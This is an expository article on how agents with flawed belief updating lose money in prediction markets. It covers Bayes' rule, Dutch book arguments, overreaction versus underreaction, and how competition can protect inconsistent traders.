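# How agents with flawed belief updating are exploited in competitive markets

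## Beliefs, prices and three ways to lose

Anyone who trades, bids at an auction or sets a price relies on beliefs about things they don't yet know, such as whether a drug will win approval, what a competitor will pay or how many customers will turn up. An agent (a person, a firm or a piece of software) that updates those beliefs badly as news comes in will sometimes pay too much or sell for too little, and whoever takes the other side of the trade keeps the difference. Philosophers of probability have long used this fact to argue about what makes a set of beliefs rational. Economists have asked whether markets drive out traders whose beliefs are wrong, and computer scientists have asked how far a learning algorithm falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Software now does much of the world's trading, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes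 agents built on large language models that search for, negotiate over and pay for goods with little or no human involvement.

### Evidence and belief

A company is waiting for a regulator to rule on a new drug. Regulators approve half of all drugs of this kind, so the managers' prior, the probability they give approval before any news, is 0.5. They then ask an adviser who correctly predicts 80% of approvals and 80% of rejections, and the adviser predicts approval. This prediction is the evidence, and the probability the managers should give approval after hearing it is the posterior.

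In 1,000 such situations, regulators approve 500 drugs, and the adviser correctly predicts approval for 400 of them. Regulators refuse the other 500, and the adviser wrongly predicts approval for 100 of those. So 400 of the adviser's 500 predictions of approval are correct, and the posterior probability of approval is 0.8. If the adviser had predicted refusal, the same count would give a 0.2 probability of approval. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's posterior is its prior times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. Here that is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Revising a probability this way is called Bayesian updating.

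The probability of approval depends on the prior as well as the adviser. If regulators approved only one such drug in ten, the same prediction would raise the probability to about 0.31. Each prediction of approval multiplies the odds by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), so two independent advisers who both predict approval take even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If the two disagree, the odds stay even. A Bayesian also cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction on average. Before the adviser speaks, the managers expect to end at 0.8 half the time and at 0.2 half the time, which averages to their current 0.5.

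### From a belief to a trade

An event contract pays 1 if a stated event happens and 0 otherwise. On Kalshi, a US exchange for such contracts, the payment is $1, and prices can range from $0.01 to $0.99 according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). Markets in event contracts are called prediction markets. Volume on prediction markets registered with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

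Suppose the contract on approval costs 0.70 and the managers believe approval has a probability of 0.8. If they buy, they expect to gain 0.30 with probability 0.8 and lose 0.70 with probability 0.2, for an average profit of 0.10 per contract. At a price of 0.80 they would expect to break even, and above it they would sell. Selling "yes" at 0.70 is the same bet as buying "no" at 0.30, so a pessimist can always trade too. An agent's belief is therefore the price at which it switches from buying to selling, at least when the stakes are small enough that risk does not affect the decision, so prices can be compared with probabilities.

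Most large exchanges, including Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, use an order book. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when somebody accepts. In an example from *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017), a buyer can pay 0.59 at once, or offer 0.58 and wait for a seller who may never come. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread. A posted order also reveals what an agent believed when it placed the order, and new information can make the order stale. If bad news breaks while an agent still has an offer to buy at 0.75 on the book, a quicker trader sells to it at that price. Message records from the London Stock Exchange, reviewed by Aldridge, show that traders frequently race to trade against stale quotes and that these races last microseconds.

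An automated market maker replaces the human counterparty with a formula. The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known version for markets with too few traders. It always quotes a price for every outcome and raises an outcome's price as people buy it. With two outcomes, the price of "yes" is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far. The constant b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a trader who thinks "yes" has a probability of 0.8 expects to gain by buying until the price reaches 0.80. That takes about 139 contracts and costs about 92, or 0.66 each on average, and the trader expects a profit of about 19. However much people trade, the operator who funds the formula can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is about 69 here.

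*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) states that a trader's best immediate move against the usual market makers is to push every price to the trader's own belief. The whole market can then see that belief, and anyone who knows better can profit by pushing the price back. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and changed to an order book in late 2022, according to *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026). Aldridge's explanation is that a subsidised counterparty is worth funding only while human ones are scarce.

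### Guaranteed loss, average loss, loss of share

Writers on the subject use "exploited" for quite different kinds of loss. The most severe is a guaranteed loss. An agent that gives both a drug's approval and its refusal a probability of 0.6 will pay 0.60 for each of two contracts, one that pays 1 if the drug is approved and one that pays 1 if it is refused. The seller collects 1.20, pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whichever way the ruling goes, and doesn't need an opinion about the drug. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

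A loss on average is far more common. Suppose an agent hears the adviser predict approval and jumps to 0.9, where Bayes' rule gives 0.8, so it is willing to buy at 0.85. It gains 0.15 four times in five and loses 0.85 once in five, for an average loss of 0.05 per contract. It may well be ahead after the first three or four trades and see nothing wrong. The seller loses money on most trades and needs enough capital to keep going. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) defines exploitation along these lines. In its model, a hostile party designs the bets, and an agent is exploitable if that party can lower the agent's expected payoff, calculated before the evidence arrives, without limit. Agents that overreact to news are exploitable in this sense, but those that underreact are not.

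An agent can also lose its share of the market's wealth without anyone trying to take it. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, model a market in which one of several states occurs each round and each agent spreads all its wealth over contracts that each pay out in one state. The price of a contract is the share of total wealth that agents put on it. Suppose two agents hold half the wealth each and the true probability of a state is 0.8. One agent puts 80% of its money on that state and the other 60%, so the price is 0.70. If the state occurs, the better-informed agent's share rises from 50% to about 57%; if not, it falls to about 33%. Its share after the round averages a little over 52%, and the next round starts from the new shares.

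All the agents in this market take prices as given and invest according to their beliefs, without designing bets or studying opponents. An agent survives if its share of total wealth stays above some positive level in the long run, and it vanishes if that share falls to zero. In a growing economy, an agent can therefore vanish even while its own wealth keeps rising.

### Six flaws

The table sets out the flaws that the literature connects with these losses, using the drug example throughout.

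| Flaw | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Stated probabilities that no single probability distribution could produce | 0.6 for approval and 0.6 for refusal |
| Overreaction | Moving a belief further from the prior than Bayesian updating would | From 0.5 to 0.9 when the posterior is 0.8 |
| Underreaction | Moving a belief in the right direction, but less far than Bayesian updating would | From 0.5 to 0.65 |
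| Overconfidence | Treating evidence as more precise, or one's forecasts as more reliable, than they are | Taking the adviser to be right 95% of the time |
| Misspecified prior | A starting set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one | Allowing only that the adviser is right 60% or 90% of the time |
| Noisy updating | Giving each new piece of evidence slightly too much or too little weight, at random | Counting one prediction as a little more than one, and the next as a little less |

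Some of these overlap. Managers who are overconfident in the adviser, believing the adviser is right 95% of the time, overreact by moving to 0.95. Managers who judge the adviser's accuracy correctly but count the same report twice also overreact, moving to 0.94. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer discuss a rule, due to the economist David Grether, that describes both overreaction and underreaction with one number, β. With two equally likely states and a correct posterior of x, the agent's belief is x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β). Setting β to 2 is equivalent to counting the report twice, and setting it to one half turns 0.8 into 0.67. Overconfidence can also occur without any news, as when it rains on only 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain.

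With a misspecified prior, by contrast, every step of the updating may be correct. If managers consider only 60% and 90% for the adviser's reliability, and the true figure is neither, they can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a record of thousands of predictions and still become almost certain of 90%. An agent with noisy updating does consider the true value, and its errors in weighting the evidence cancel out on average, but Easley and colleagues show that it can still fail to settle on the truth.

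Coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who assigns probability 1 to a drug's approval and 0 to its refusal obeys every law of probability, so no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees someone else a profit. But if the regulator refuses the drug, the forecaster loses every bet they made on approval.

Good calibration does not guarantee coherence either. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose a forecaster hears the adviser's prediction on every drug but uses it only when asked about refusal. When asked whether the regulator will approve a drug, it always answers 0.5, and half the drugs are approved. When asked whether the regulator will refuse a drug, it answers 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the adviser's prediction, and refusals follow 80% and 20% of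 the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its probabilities of approval and refusal for any one drug add up to 1.3 or 0.7, and a bettor who asks it both questions can make a guaranteed profit.

Finally, accuracy alone does not guarantee profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026; one author works at Kalshi's research arm) gives simple examples of a forecaster who is less accurate than the market but profits, and one who is more accurate but loses. In the first, the forecast is 0.9, the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.6. The forecaster still earns 0.10 per contract on average, because the forecast and the truth are both above the price, so buying is profitable. In the second, three outcomes have prices of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01 and true probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. A forecast of 0.61, 0.39 and 0 is closer to the truth than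 the prices are, as measured by squared error. But if the forecaster bets only on the first outcome, where the gap between forecast and price is widest, it loses 0.05 per contract on average. Betting on all three in proportion to the gaps, and selling where the forecast was below the price, would have given it an expected profit. Whether a wrong belief loses money therefore depends on both the price and how the bets are sized.

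### What a rival needs

The knowledge and abilities a rival needs to profit from a flaw vary greatly from one flaw to another. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that the classical argument that non-Bayesians lose money gives the bookie a lot of power: he offers bets both before and after the evidence arrives, sees the evidence himself and knows the agent's mistaken belief. The hostile party in their own model knows how reliable the evidence is and how the agent responds to it, but never sees what the agent saw. He can, however, write the bets himself, at any stakes. In the market of Easley and colleagues, the agents who gain wealth only need better beliefs than the loser's and don't have to know anything about the loser.

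Outside the models, a rival also has to find a trade that the agent will accept and that is large enough to be worth making, and then pay the transaction costs. Gu and colleagues list spreads, fees and limited liquidity among the reasons a correct forecast may not produce a profit on real exchanges. An agent that will pay 0.81 for a contract worth 0.80 is making a mistake, but if the trade costs a seller 0.02, no seller can profit from it.

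## Inconsistent beliefs and guaranteed losses

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a drug's approval and 0.5 to its refusal is open to a Dutch book, because a rival can sell it a contract on each outcome for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the rival would instead buy both contracts from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability could be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Later writers turned the remark into an argument for obeying those laws. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* examines, an agent that gives an event a probability of q will bet on it or against it at a price of q. If the agent's probabilities break the laws, a clever bettor can offer it a set of such bets that guarantees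 it a loss. Obeying the laws removes that danger, so the agent ought to obey them.

The laws of probability are that no probability is negative, that a certain event has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. A rival can profit from an agent whose beliefs break any of these laws. For example, an agent that gives 0.95 to "the regulator will either approve the drug or not" will sell, for 0.95, a contract that is certain to pay 1. Another agent gives 0.3 to approval this year, 0.2 to a first approval next year and 0.6 to approval in either year. A rival buys the two single-year contracts from it for a total of 0.50, sells it the two-year contract for 0.60 and keeps the 0.10 difference, because the payouts cancel.

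In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that if an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Together with the converse, this means that stated probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, credit this combined result to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

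If an agent's beliefs are inconsistent, a rival can construct a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss, using only the agent's prices and a list of which events can occur together. If a regulator has privately decided to refuse approval and an agent still gives approval a probability of 0.8, a rival can also guarantee the agent a loss, but only if the rival knows about the decision.

### The largest profit a rival can guarantee

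Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, which they call the arbitrage profit. Let p_i be the agent's probability for event i, and let b_i be the number of contracts on that event that the bettor buys, with a negative number for a sale. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's profit under outcome j is the sum of b_i × (M_ij − p_i) over all the events. The arbitrage profit is

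max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize its profit under the worst outcome. Without the limit on total stakes, it could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. Profit under each outcome is a linear function of the stakes, so the bettor's problem is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With prices of 0.60 and 0.50, the bettor does best by selling half a contract on each outcome, which guarantees a profit of 0.05.

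The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent pair here is 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 below the stated number. If these were the true probabilities, both contracts would be overpriced by 0.05, so a bettor with one unit to stake would earn at most 0.05 on average, however it divided the stake. The guaranteed profit is the least the bettor can receive, so it can't exceed that average.

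The bettor can always earn the full distance, even against an opponent who picks the probabilities of the outcomes to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor stakes everything on the event whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability, and earns that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities nearest to the prices, because they make this gap as small as possible. Duality, a standard property of linear programs, means that the bettor can do equally well by choosing first. Its stakes then earn at least that amount on average against any probabilities the opponent might pick, including certainty of any one outcome, so the profit is guaranteed.

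In an example from the paper, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's next daily return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range, sell a third of a contract on the wide one, and gain about 0.011 whatever the share does. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 would make the three probabilities coherent.

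When an agent is asked about more events, the arbitrage profit a bettor can make from its answers may rise but cannot fall, because the bettor can ignore the extra contracts. A low arbitrage profit on a short list of questions is therefore weak evidence that the agent's beliefs are coherent in general.

### Changing a belief by the wrong amount

An agent can hold coherent probabilities every day and still be sure to lose, if it changes them wrongly from one day to the next. The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets that shows this, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Let E be the event that the adviser predicts approval, and H the event that the regulator approves the drug. The managers give E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.8 conditional on E. But they overreact to good news, and if the adviser does predict approval, they will raise their probability for H to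 0.9.

Before the adviser speaks, a rival pays the managers 0.80 for a conditional bet on H, which pays 1 if the regulator approves the drug. If the adviser predicts refusal, the managers cancel the bet and return the 0.80. The rival also sells them, for 0.05, a bet that pays 0.10 if the adviser predicts approval. If the adviser does predict approval, the rival sells them a contract on H at their new price of 0.90.

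| What happens | Conditional bet | Contract sold at 0.90 | Bet on the prediction | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser predicts approval, regulator approves | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Adviser predicts approval, regulator refuses | −0.80 | +0.90 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Adviser predicts refusal | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The managers think each trade is fair when they make it. The rival gains by buying at 0.80 what it later sells at 0.90, and the small bet on the prediction shifts part of that gain to the case in which the adviser predicts refusal. The guaranteed profit is the probability of the evidence times the size of the error, here 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

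The rival can build a conditional bet from two ordinary contracts, so this works even if no exchange offers one. The first contract costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the adviser predicts approval and the regulator approves. The second also costs 0.40 and pays 0.80 if the adviser predicts refusal.

Updating too little is just as dangerous here. If the managers will raise their probability only to 0.65, the rival first sells them the conditional bet at 0.80 and, for 0.075, a bet that pays 0.15 if the adviser predicts approval. If the adviser does predict approval, the rival then buys H back at 0.65. The rival gains 0.075 in every case. Agents that underreact are safe in the model of von Beringe and Whitmeyer because the hostile party can offer bets only after the news arrives and doesn't see what the news is.

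Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: an agent that updates by Bayes' rule avoids this kind of loss, even if its model of the world is wrong. Managers who mistakenly think the adviser is right 95% of the time, and who move to 0.95 when the adviser predicts approval, are updating as they had planned. They will overpay for contracts and lose money on average, but these bets can't guarantee a loss.

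### What the rival must know in advance

The rival has to buy the conditional bet before the adviser speaks, so it must already know which way the managers will err. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no strategy guarantees a profit against people who simply change their minds when the time comes. Suppose the rival expects the managers to move to 0.9, but they move to 0.7. The rival bought at 0.80 and can sell at only 0.70, so after paying out on the bet on the prediction, it is down 0.15.

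The rival can sometimes insure itself with another bet that pays if the managers don't move as planned, but only if the managers assign a definite probability to how they will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument shows, at most, that nobody should plan to break Bayes' rule. A trading program with a fixed updating rule meets this condition more easily than a person does, because a rival that has seen how it responds to similar news can predict its next response.

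The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if they overlap, a rival can construct a Dutch book even against an agent that applies Bayes' rule to whatever it learns. Suppose the regulator will approve exactly one of three drugs, A, B or C, and each is equally likely. An informant will rule out either A or C, but never B. If the agent treats "not A" as evidence, its probability for B rises from one third to one half, and "not C" has the same effect. The rival buys a bet on B from the agent at 0.33 beforehand and sells it back at 0.50 whatever the informant reports.

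The agent can protect itself by treating "the informant ruled out A" as its evidence. Only one of the two possible reports can occur, and if the informant chooses at random between them when the regulator is going to approve B, the probability of B stays at one third. An agent that ignores how the evidence reached it can lose even if it applies the formula correctly.

### Declining the bets

The simplest objection is that an agent can turn a bet down. It may distrust the person offering, or notice that it is about to pay 1.10 for two contracts that together pay 1. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in 1976 by describing an agent that must state its prices and let an opponent choose the side and size of every bet. Even then, the agent loses only if the opponent is trying to win, because a generous opponent could use the same inconsistent prices to guarantee the agent a profit. Few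 people are in this position, but a dealer who posts prices for both buying and selling comes close, because others choose which side to take. The dealer can still limit the size of each trade and withdraw its prices.

Bets that are fair one at a time may also be unacceptable together. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse both together, because losing both would leave her without bus fare. An agent that checks each new trade against everything it already holds can avoid many Dutch books in the same way, including the one at 0.60 and 0.50, without correcting its beliefs.

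Defenders of the argument usually respond that the Dutch book is meant to expose an inconsistency, not to predict that the agent will lose money. Ramsey objected that such an agent's choices depend on how the options are presented. The agent in the first example values a certain payment of 1 at 1.10 if it comes as two contracts, and at 1 if it comes as cash, which is a fault even if no rival ever appears. This version of the argument is more convincing, but the size of any actual loss still depends on the trades the agent accepts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rationality doesn't require an agent's preferences to be consistent across every situation, and that agents without such consistency can avoid exploitation.

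Some incoherence is also too hard to remove. Logic determines whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, so the laws of probability require an agent to assign that claim a probability of either 0 or 1. But an agent that hasn't done the calculation would be more sensible to answer 0.5 than to guess 0 or 1. A rival can be certain of winning only if it has done the calculation. In practice, a rival must find the logical connections between events before it can profit from an agent that missed them.

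### Looking ahead, and limits on stakes

Managers who know that they will overreact to good news can foresee the whole sequence of trades. If they turn down the early bets, the rival no longer has a guaranteed profit, but the managers save no money on average, because the conditional bet at 0.80 and the small bet on the prediction are fair by their present beliefs. The expected loss comes entirely from buying at 0.90 after the news, and a rival willing to take some risk can still sell to them then. To avoid that loss, the managers have to restrict in advance what they can do later.

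Foresight of this kind conflicts with a principle that van Fraassen called Reflection, under which a person should give H a probability of 0.9 today on the supposition that she will give it 0.9 tomorrow. Anyone who breaks the principle is open to a Dutch book. But David Christensen described a man who has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. He would be foolish to adopt that belief now. He is open to a Dutch book because he judges his future self correctly.

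The arguments also omit the size of the bets. At high stakes an agent may refuse a fair bet because it can't afford to lose, and at very low stakes it may not bother to trade. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small so that money is a fair measure of what the bets are worth to the agent. Small stakes make sense for measuring beliefs, but they limit what a rival can earn. At a profit of 0.05 per contract, a rival needs 20,000 contracts to make 1,000. The rival's profit also isn't guaranteed if the agent can't pay what it owes on the contracts the rival bought.

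### Competition among exploiters

Economists have used Dutch books to dismiss unusual preferences and beliefs. Laibson's 2018 lecture, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two versions of the argument. In one, people with such preferences go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. In the other, few people can have such preferences, because people are rarely seen trading themselves into poverty. Laibson and Yariv (2007) argue in *Safety in Markets* that competition can prevent the losses without changing the preferences.

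Laibson gives the example of somebody who believes eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops compete to sell apples and charge them the same price as everybody else. But if they believe only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them almost anything.

His main example is a consumer he calls Naif, who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Naif counts consumption on any later day half as much as consumption on the current day. Today, Naif values the two later days equally and wants to even out consumption between them. Tomorrow, Naif will want to consume more that day, but doesn't expect this change. The table shows Naif's consumption on each day when there is one trader and when traders compete.

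| Stage | A single trader makes all the offers | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers just enough to make Naif accept each time, and Naif ends up with less on every day. If there are several traders, they outbid one another for Naif's business until none makes a profit. Naif then trades twice and gets back to the starting point. A consumer with the same preferences who foresees the change loses nothing, even to the single trader.

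Laibson and Yariv prove the general result that, in an economy in equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, but their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. A lack of visible Dutch books is therefore poor evidence that people's preferences are consistent. The theorem also requires an equilibrium to exist, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) points out that changing tastes can prevent one.

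The theorem is about consumption over time, but competition can similarly protect an agent with inconsistent probabilities. A seller can supply a pair of contracts, one that pays on approval and one that pays on refusal, at a cost of 1. If several sellers compete for the agent that would pay 1.10 for the pair, the price falls to about 1 and the agent breaks even. After the adviser's good news, managers who would pay 0.90 for H can buy it at 0.80 if enough well-informed traders are selling.

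The agent has this protection only when it buys at prices other people set. If it posts orders to buy at 0.60 and 0.50, rivals compete to fill them first, and the winner trades at the agent's own prices. The agent also has no protection when it negotiates privately with one dealer.

Trading costs weaken the protection too. Naif's two trades cancel out, so if each one costs 0.01, Naif ends up 0.02 worse off. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, find that once trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only when people wrongly predict their own behaviour. A consumer who foresaw that the second trade would undo the first wouldn't pay for either.

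Firms that compete for new customers can also have a monopoly over them once they have signed up. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka describe firms that then charge these customers unexpectedly high prices. Laibson uses a model of banks to explain why competitors don't stop this. Suppose an account costs 100 to run. Half of customers fail to foresee 40 in later fees, and the other half avoid the fees through effort worth 10. Competition pushes the price of opening an account down to 80, at which the bank breaks even. Customers who overlook the fees pay 120, while those who avoid them spend the equivalent of 90, including their effort. An honest bank charging 100 with no fees could warn everyone, but the customers it taught would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees.

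Competition also does less to lower mark-ups when buyers misjudge each seller's product separately. If their errors follow a normal distribution, increasing the number of firms from ten to a million only reduces the mark-up to about a third of its original level, because with more firms there is always one that a given buyer overrates. Event contracts on an exchange are less prone to this problem because all contracts on the same outcome are identical and buyers can compare prices directly.

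Even where competition rules out a Dutch book, trading can leave an agent worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer with the same preferences as Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days, trades in a competitive market and ends with 3, 2 and 1. The consumer still has 6 units in total, so nobody has taken any. But the original allocation was better according to the consumer's preferences on each of the three days.

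## Reacting too much or too little to news

Lewis's bets work whether the managers overreact or underreact, because the rival trades with them both before and after the adviser speaks. In von Beringe and Whitmeyer's model, a weaker rival trades only afterwards, without knowing what the adviser said, and can exploit overreaction but not underreaction.

### A rival who can't see the news

In the model, the agent and the rival start with the same correct prior. The agent privately sees a signal, here the adviser's prediction, and revises its belief by a rule that may differ from Bayes' rule. The rival then offers a menu of bets, and the agent takes the one it likes best or declines them all and gets nothing. The rival knows the agent's rule, but he must offer the same menu whichever prediction the agent has heard.

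Multiplying every payment on a menu by 1,000 doesn't change the agent's choices, but it raises an average loss of 0.05 over all the predictions and rulings to 50. The rival therefore only has to find a menu on which the agent loses on average, however small the loss.

Grether's rule, which describes both errors with the single number β, gives these beliefs when the adviser is right 80% of the time.

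| Adviser's prediction | Correct belief (β = 1) | Overreaction (β = 2) | Underreaction (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

### One bet is enough against overreaction

Suppose the rival offers to sell the overreacting agent an approval contract for 0.90. If the adviser has predicted approval, the agent values the contract at 0.94 and buys it. The contract is worth 0.80, so the agent loses 0.10 on average. If the adviser has predicted refusal, the agent declines the offer. The two predictions are equally likely, so the average loss across both cases is 0.05. The rival can double this loss by also offering to buy a contract for 0.10, because after a prediction of refusal the agent will sell a contract worth 0.20 at that price.

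An agent that reasons correctly would never accept either bet, since its belief is always 0.20 or 0.80. The overreacting agent's belief of 0.94 lies outside the range between those values, so any price between 0.80 and 0.94 is higher than any correct belief but lower than the overreacting agent's.

The same idea works with more outcomes. With three outcomes, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs after three possible signals form the corners of a smaller triangle inside it. If the agent's belief falls outside the smaller triangle, a straight line can separate the belief from that triangle. The rival designs a bet whose expected payoff is zero for beliefs on the line, positive for those on the agent's side and negative for those on the other. The agent accepts the bet and loses money on average, whichever signal arrives.

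An agent can overreact and stay within the range of correct beliefs. Suppose the adviser has three possible reports, which justify beliefs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent moves to 0.7 after the middle one but responds correctly to the others. If the rival offers a contract at 0.65, the agent loses 0.05 after the middle report and gains 0.15 after the best one. On average, the agent loses 0.015 if the reports occur 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, but gains 0.03 if they occur 40%, 30% and 30% of the time.

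An agent with the wrong base rate always overreacts to one of two possible signals. If managers think regulators approve 60% of such drugs, when the true figure is 50%, they raise their estimate of the chance of approval too high after a prediction of approval, to 0.86, and don't lower it enough after a prediction of refusal, to 0.27. The rival can exploit the first error.

Confirmation bias can also be exploited, even if it never produces an extreme belief. In a model by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, people sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in its favour. Suppose the managers misread one in ten predictions of refusal as predictions of approval, and the rival offers them a contract at 0.79. When the adviser has predicted approval, they gain 0.01 on average. When they have misread a refusal, they pay 0.79 for something worth 0.20. Misreadings happen only 5% of the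 time, but the managers still lose about 0.025 on average.

### Why underreaction is safer

After good news, the agent with β = 0.5 values a contract at 0.67 when it is worth 0.80. The rival can try to profit by offering to buy it for 0.70. The agent sells and loses 0.10 on average. But the rival has to make the same offer after bad news, when the agent values the contract at 0.33 and also sells. The contract is then worth 0.20, so the agent gains 0.50 on average. Across good and bad news, the agent's average gain is 0.20.

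A different price doesn't help the rival. To get the agent to sell too cheaply after good news, the rival must bid more than 0.67. The agent will then sell at that price after bad news too, so the rival buys the contract regardless of the news, and it is worth only 0.50 on average.

An underreacting agent's belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior. The expected payoff of any single bet is linear in the probability, so a bet with a positive expected payoff at the agent's belief but a negative one at the correct posterior must have an even higher expected payoff at the prior. The correct posteriors average out to the prior, so taking this bet after every signal would be profitable on average. If the agent declines the bet after some signal, its expected payoff at the correct posterior is negative, so declining increases the average profit.

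The rival could also offer several bets, hoping to tempt the agent away from the profitable one after bad news. He might keep the bid of 0.70 for one contract and also offer to buy two at 0.55 each. After bad news, the agent prefers to sell two because it expects a gain of 0.43 instead of 0.37. But the true average gain from selling two is 0.70, so the rival loses more than the 0.50 he was losing before. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove by induction that no menu of bets, however long, gives an underreacting agent an average loss.

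If there are only two possible signals, an agent is safe from this rival only if it underreacts or updates correctly. An agent that updates in the wrong direction can lose money. For example, if it lowers its probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.4 after a prediction of approval, and correctly to 0.2 after a prediction of refusal, it will sell at a bid of 0.45 in both cases, even though the contract is worth 0.50 on average.

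An agent that underreacts still misses profitable trades. If the contract is for sale at 0.75, an agent that updates correctly buys after good news and gains 0.05 on average, while the underreacting agent values it at 0.67 and stays out. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes this as a failure to take advantage of information. Because of this failure, better information doesn't always make the agent better off. The agent can't do worse than it would by refusing every bet, but it may earn much less than a Bayesian would.

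Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments found that people mostly underreact when they know the prior and the accuracy of the signal. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction is common because it is safer than overreaction, but their theorem doesn't show that people came to underreact for this reason. Surveys of professional forecasters, households and investors, however, find overreaction. Cuimin Ba and co-authors suggest that the findings differ because people overreact in more complex situations.

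### A rival who knows the news

The protection disappears if the rival also sees the signal. He can then bid 0.70 only after good news, and the underreacting agent loses 0.10 on average each time. After bad news, he can offer to sell a contract for 0.30. The agent values it at 0.33 and buys, although it is worth only 0.20, so the agent again loses 0.10 on average.

The rival can profit without being certain of the news. Suppose he bids 0.70 whenever he believes the adviser has predicted approval. The agent loses 0.10 each time he is right and gains 0.50 each time he is wrong, so he profits if he is right more than five times in six. In many markets the rival will know exactly what news the agent has received, because a company's results or a regulator's announcement usually reaches everybody at about the same time.

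The theorem protects an agent that, as in the model, only accepts or declines a rival's offers, but not one whose posted prices reveal its news. If the underreacting agent posts its belief as a price at which it will buy or sell, a rival who knows its updating rule can infer from a quote of 0.67 that the adviser predicted approval. The rival then buys at 0.67 and gains 0.13 on average. After a prediction of refusal, the quote is 0.33, and the rival gains the same amount by selling.

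### The size of the bets and what the rival must know

The loss is unlimited only if the agent accepts bets of any size. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer measure payoffs in units of utility, so larger stakes never make the agent more cautious. When the bets are in money, the agent's budget and dislike of risk both limit the loss. An agent with 900 to spend can buy at most 1,000 contracts at 0.90, and loses 100 on average if it does. Limiting the stakes reduces the loss from overreacting but doesn't eliminate it, whereas the uninformed rival can't exploit an underreacting agent at any stakes.

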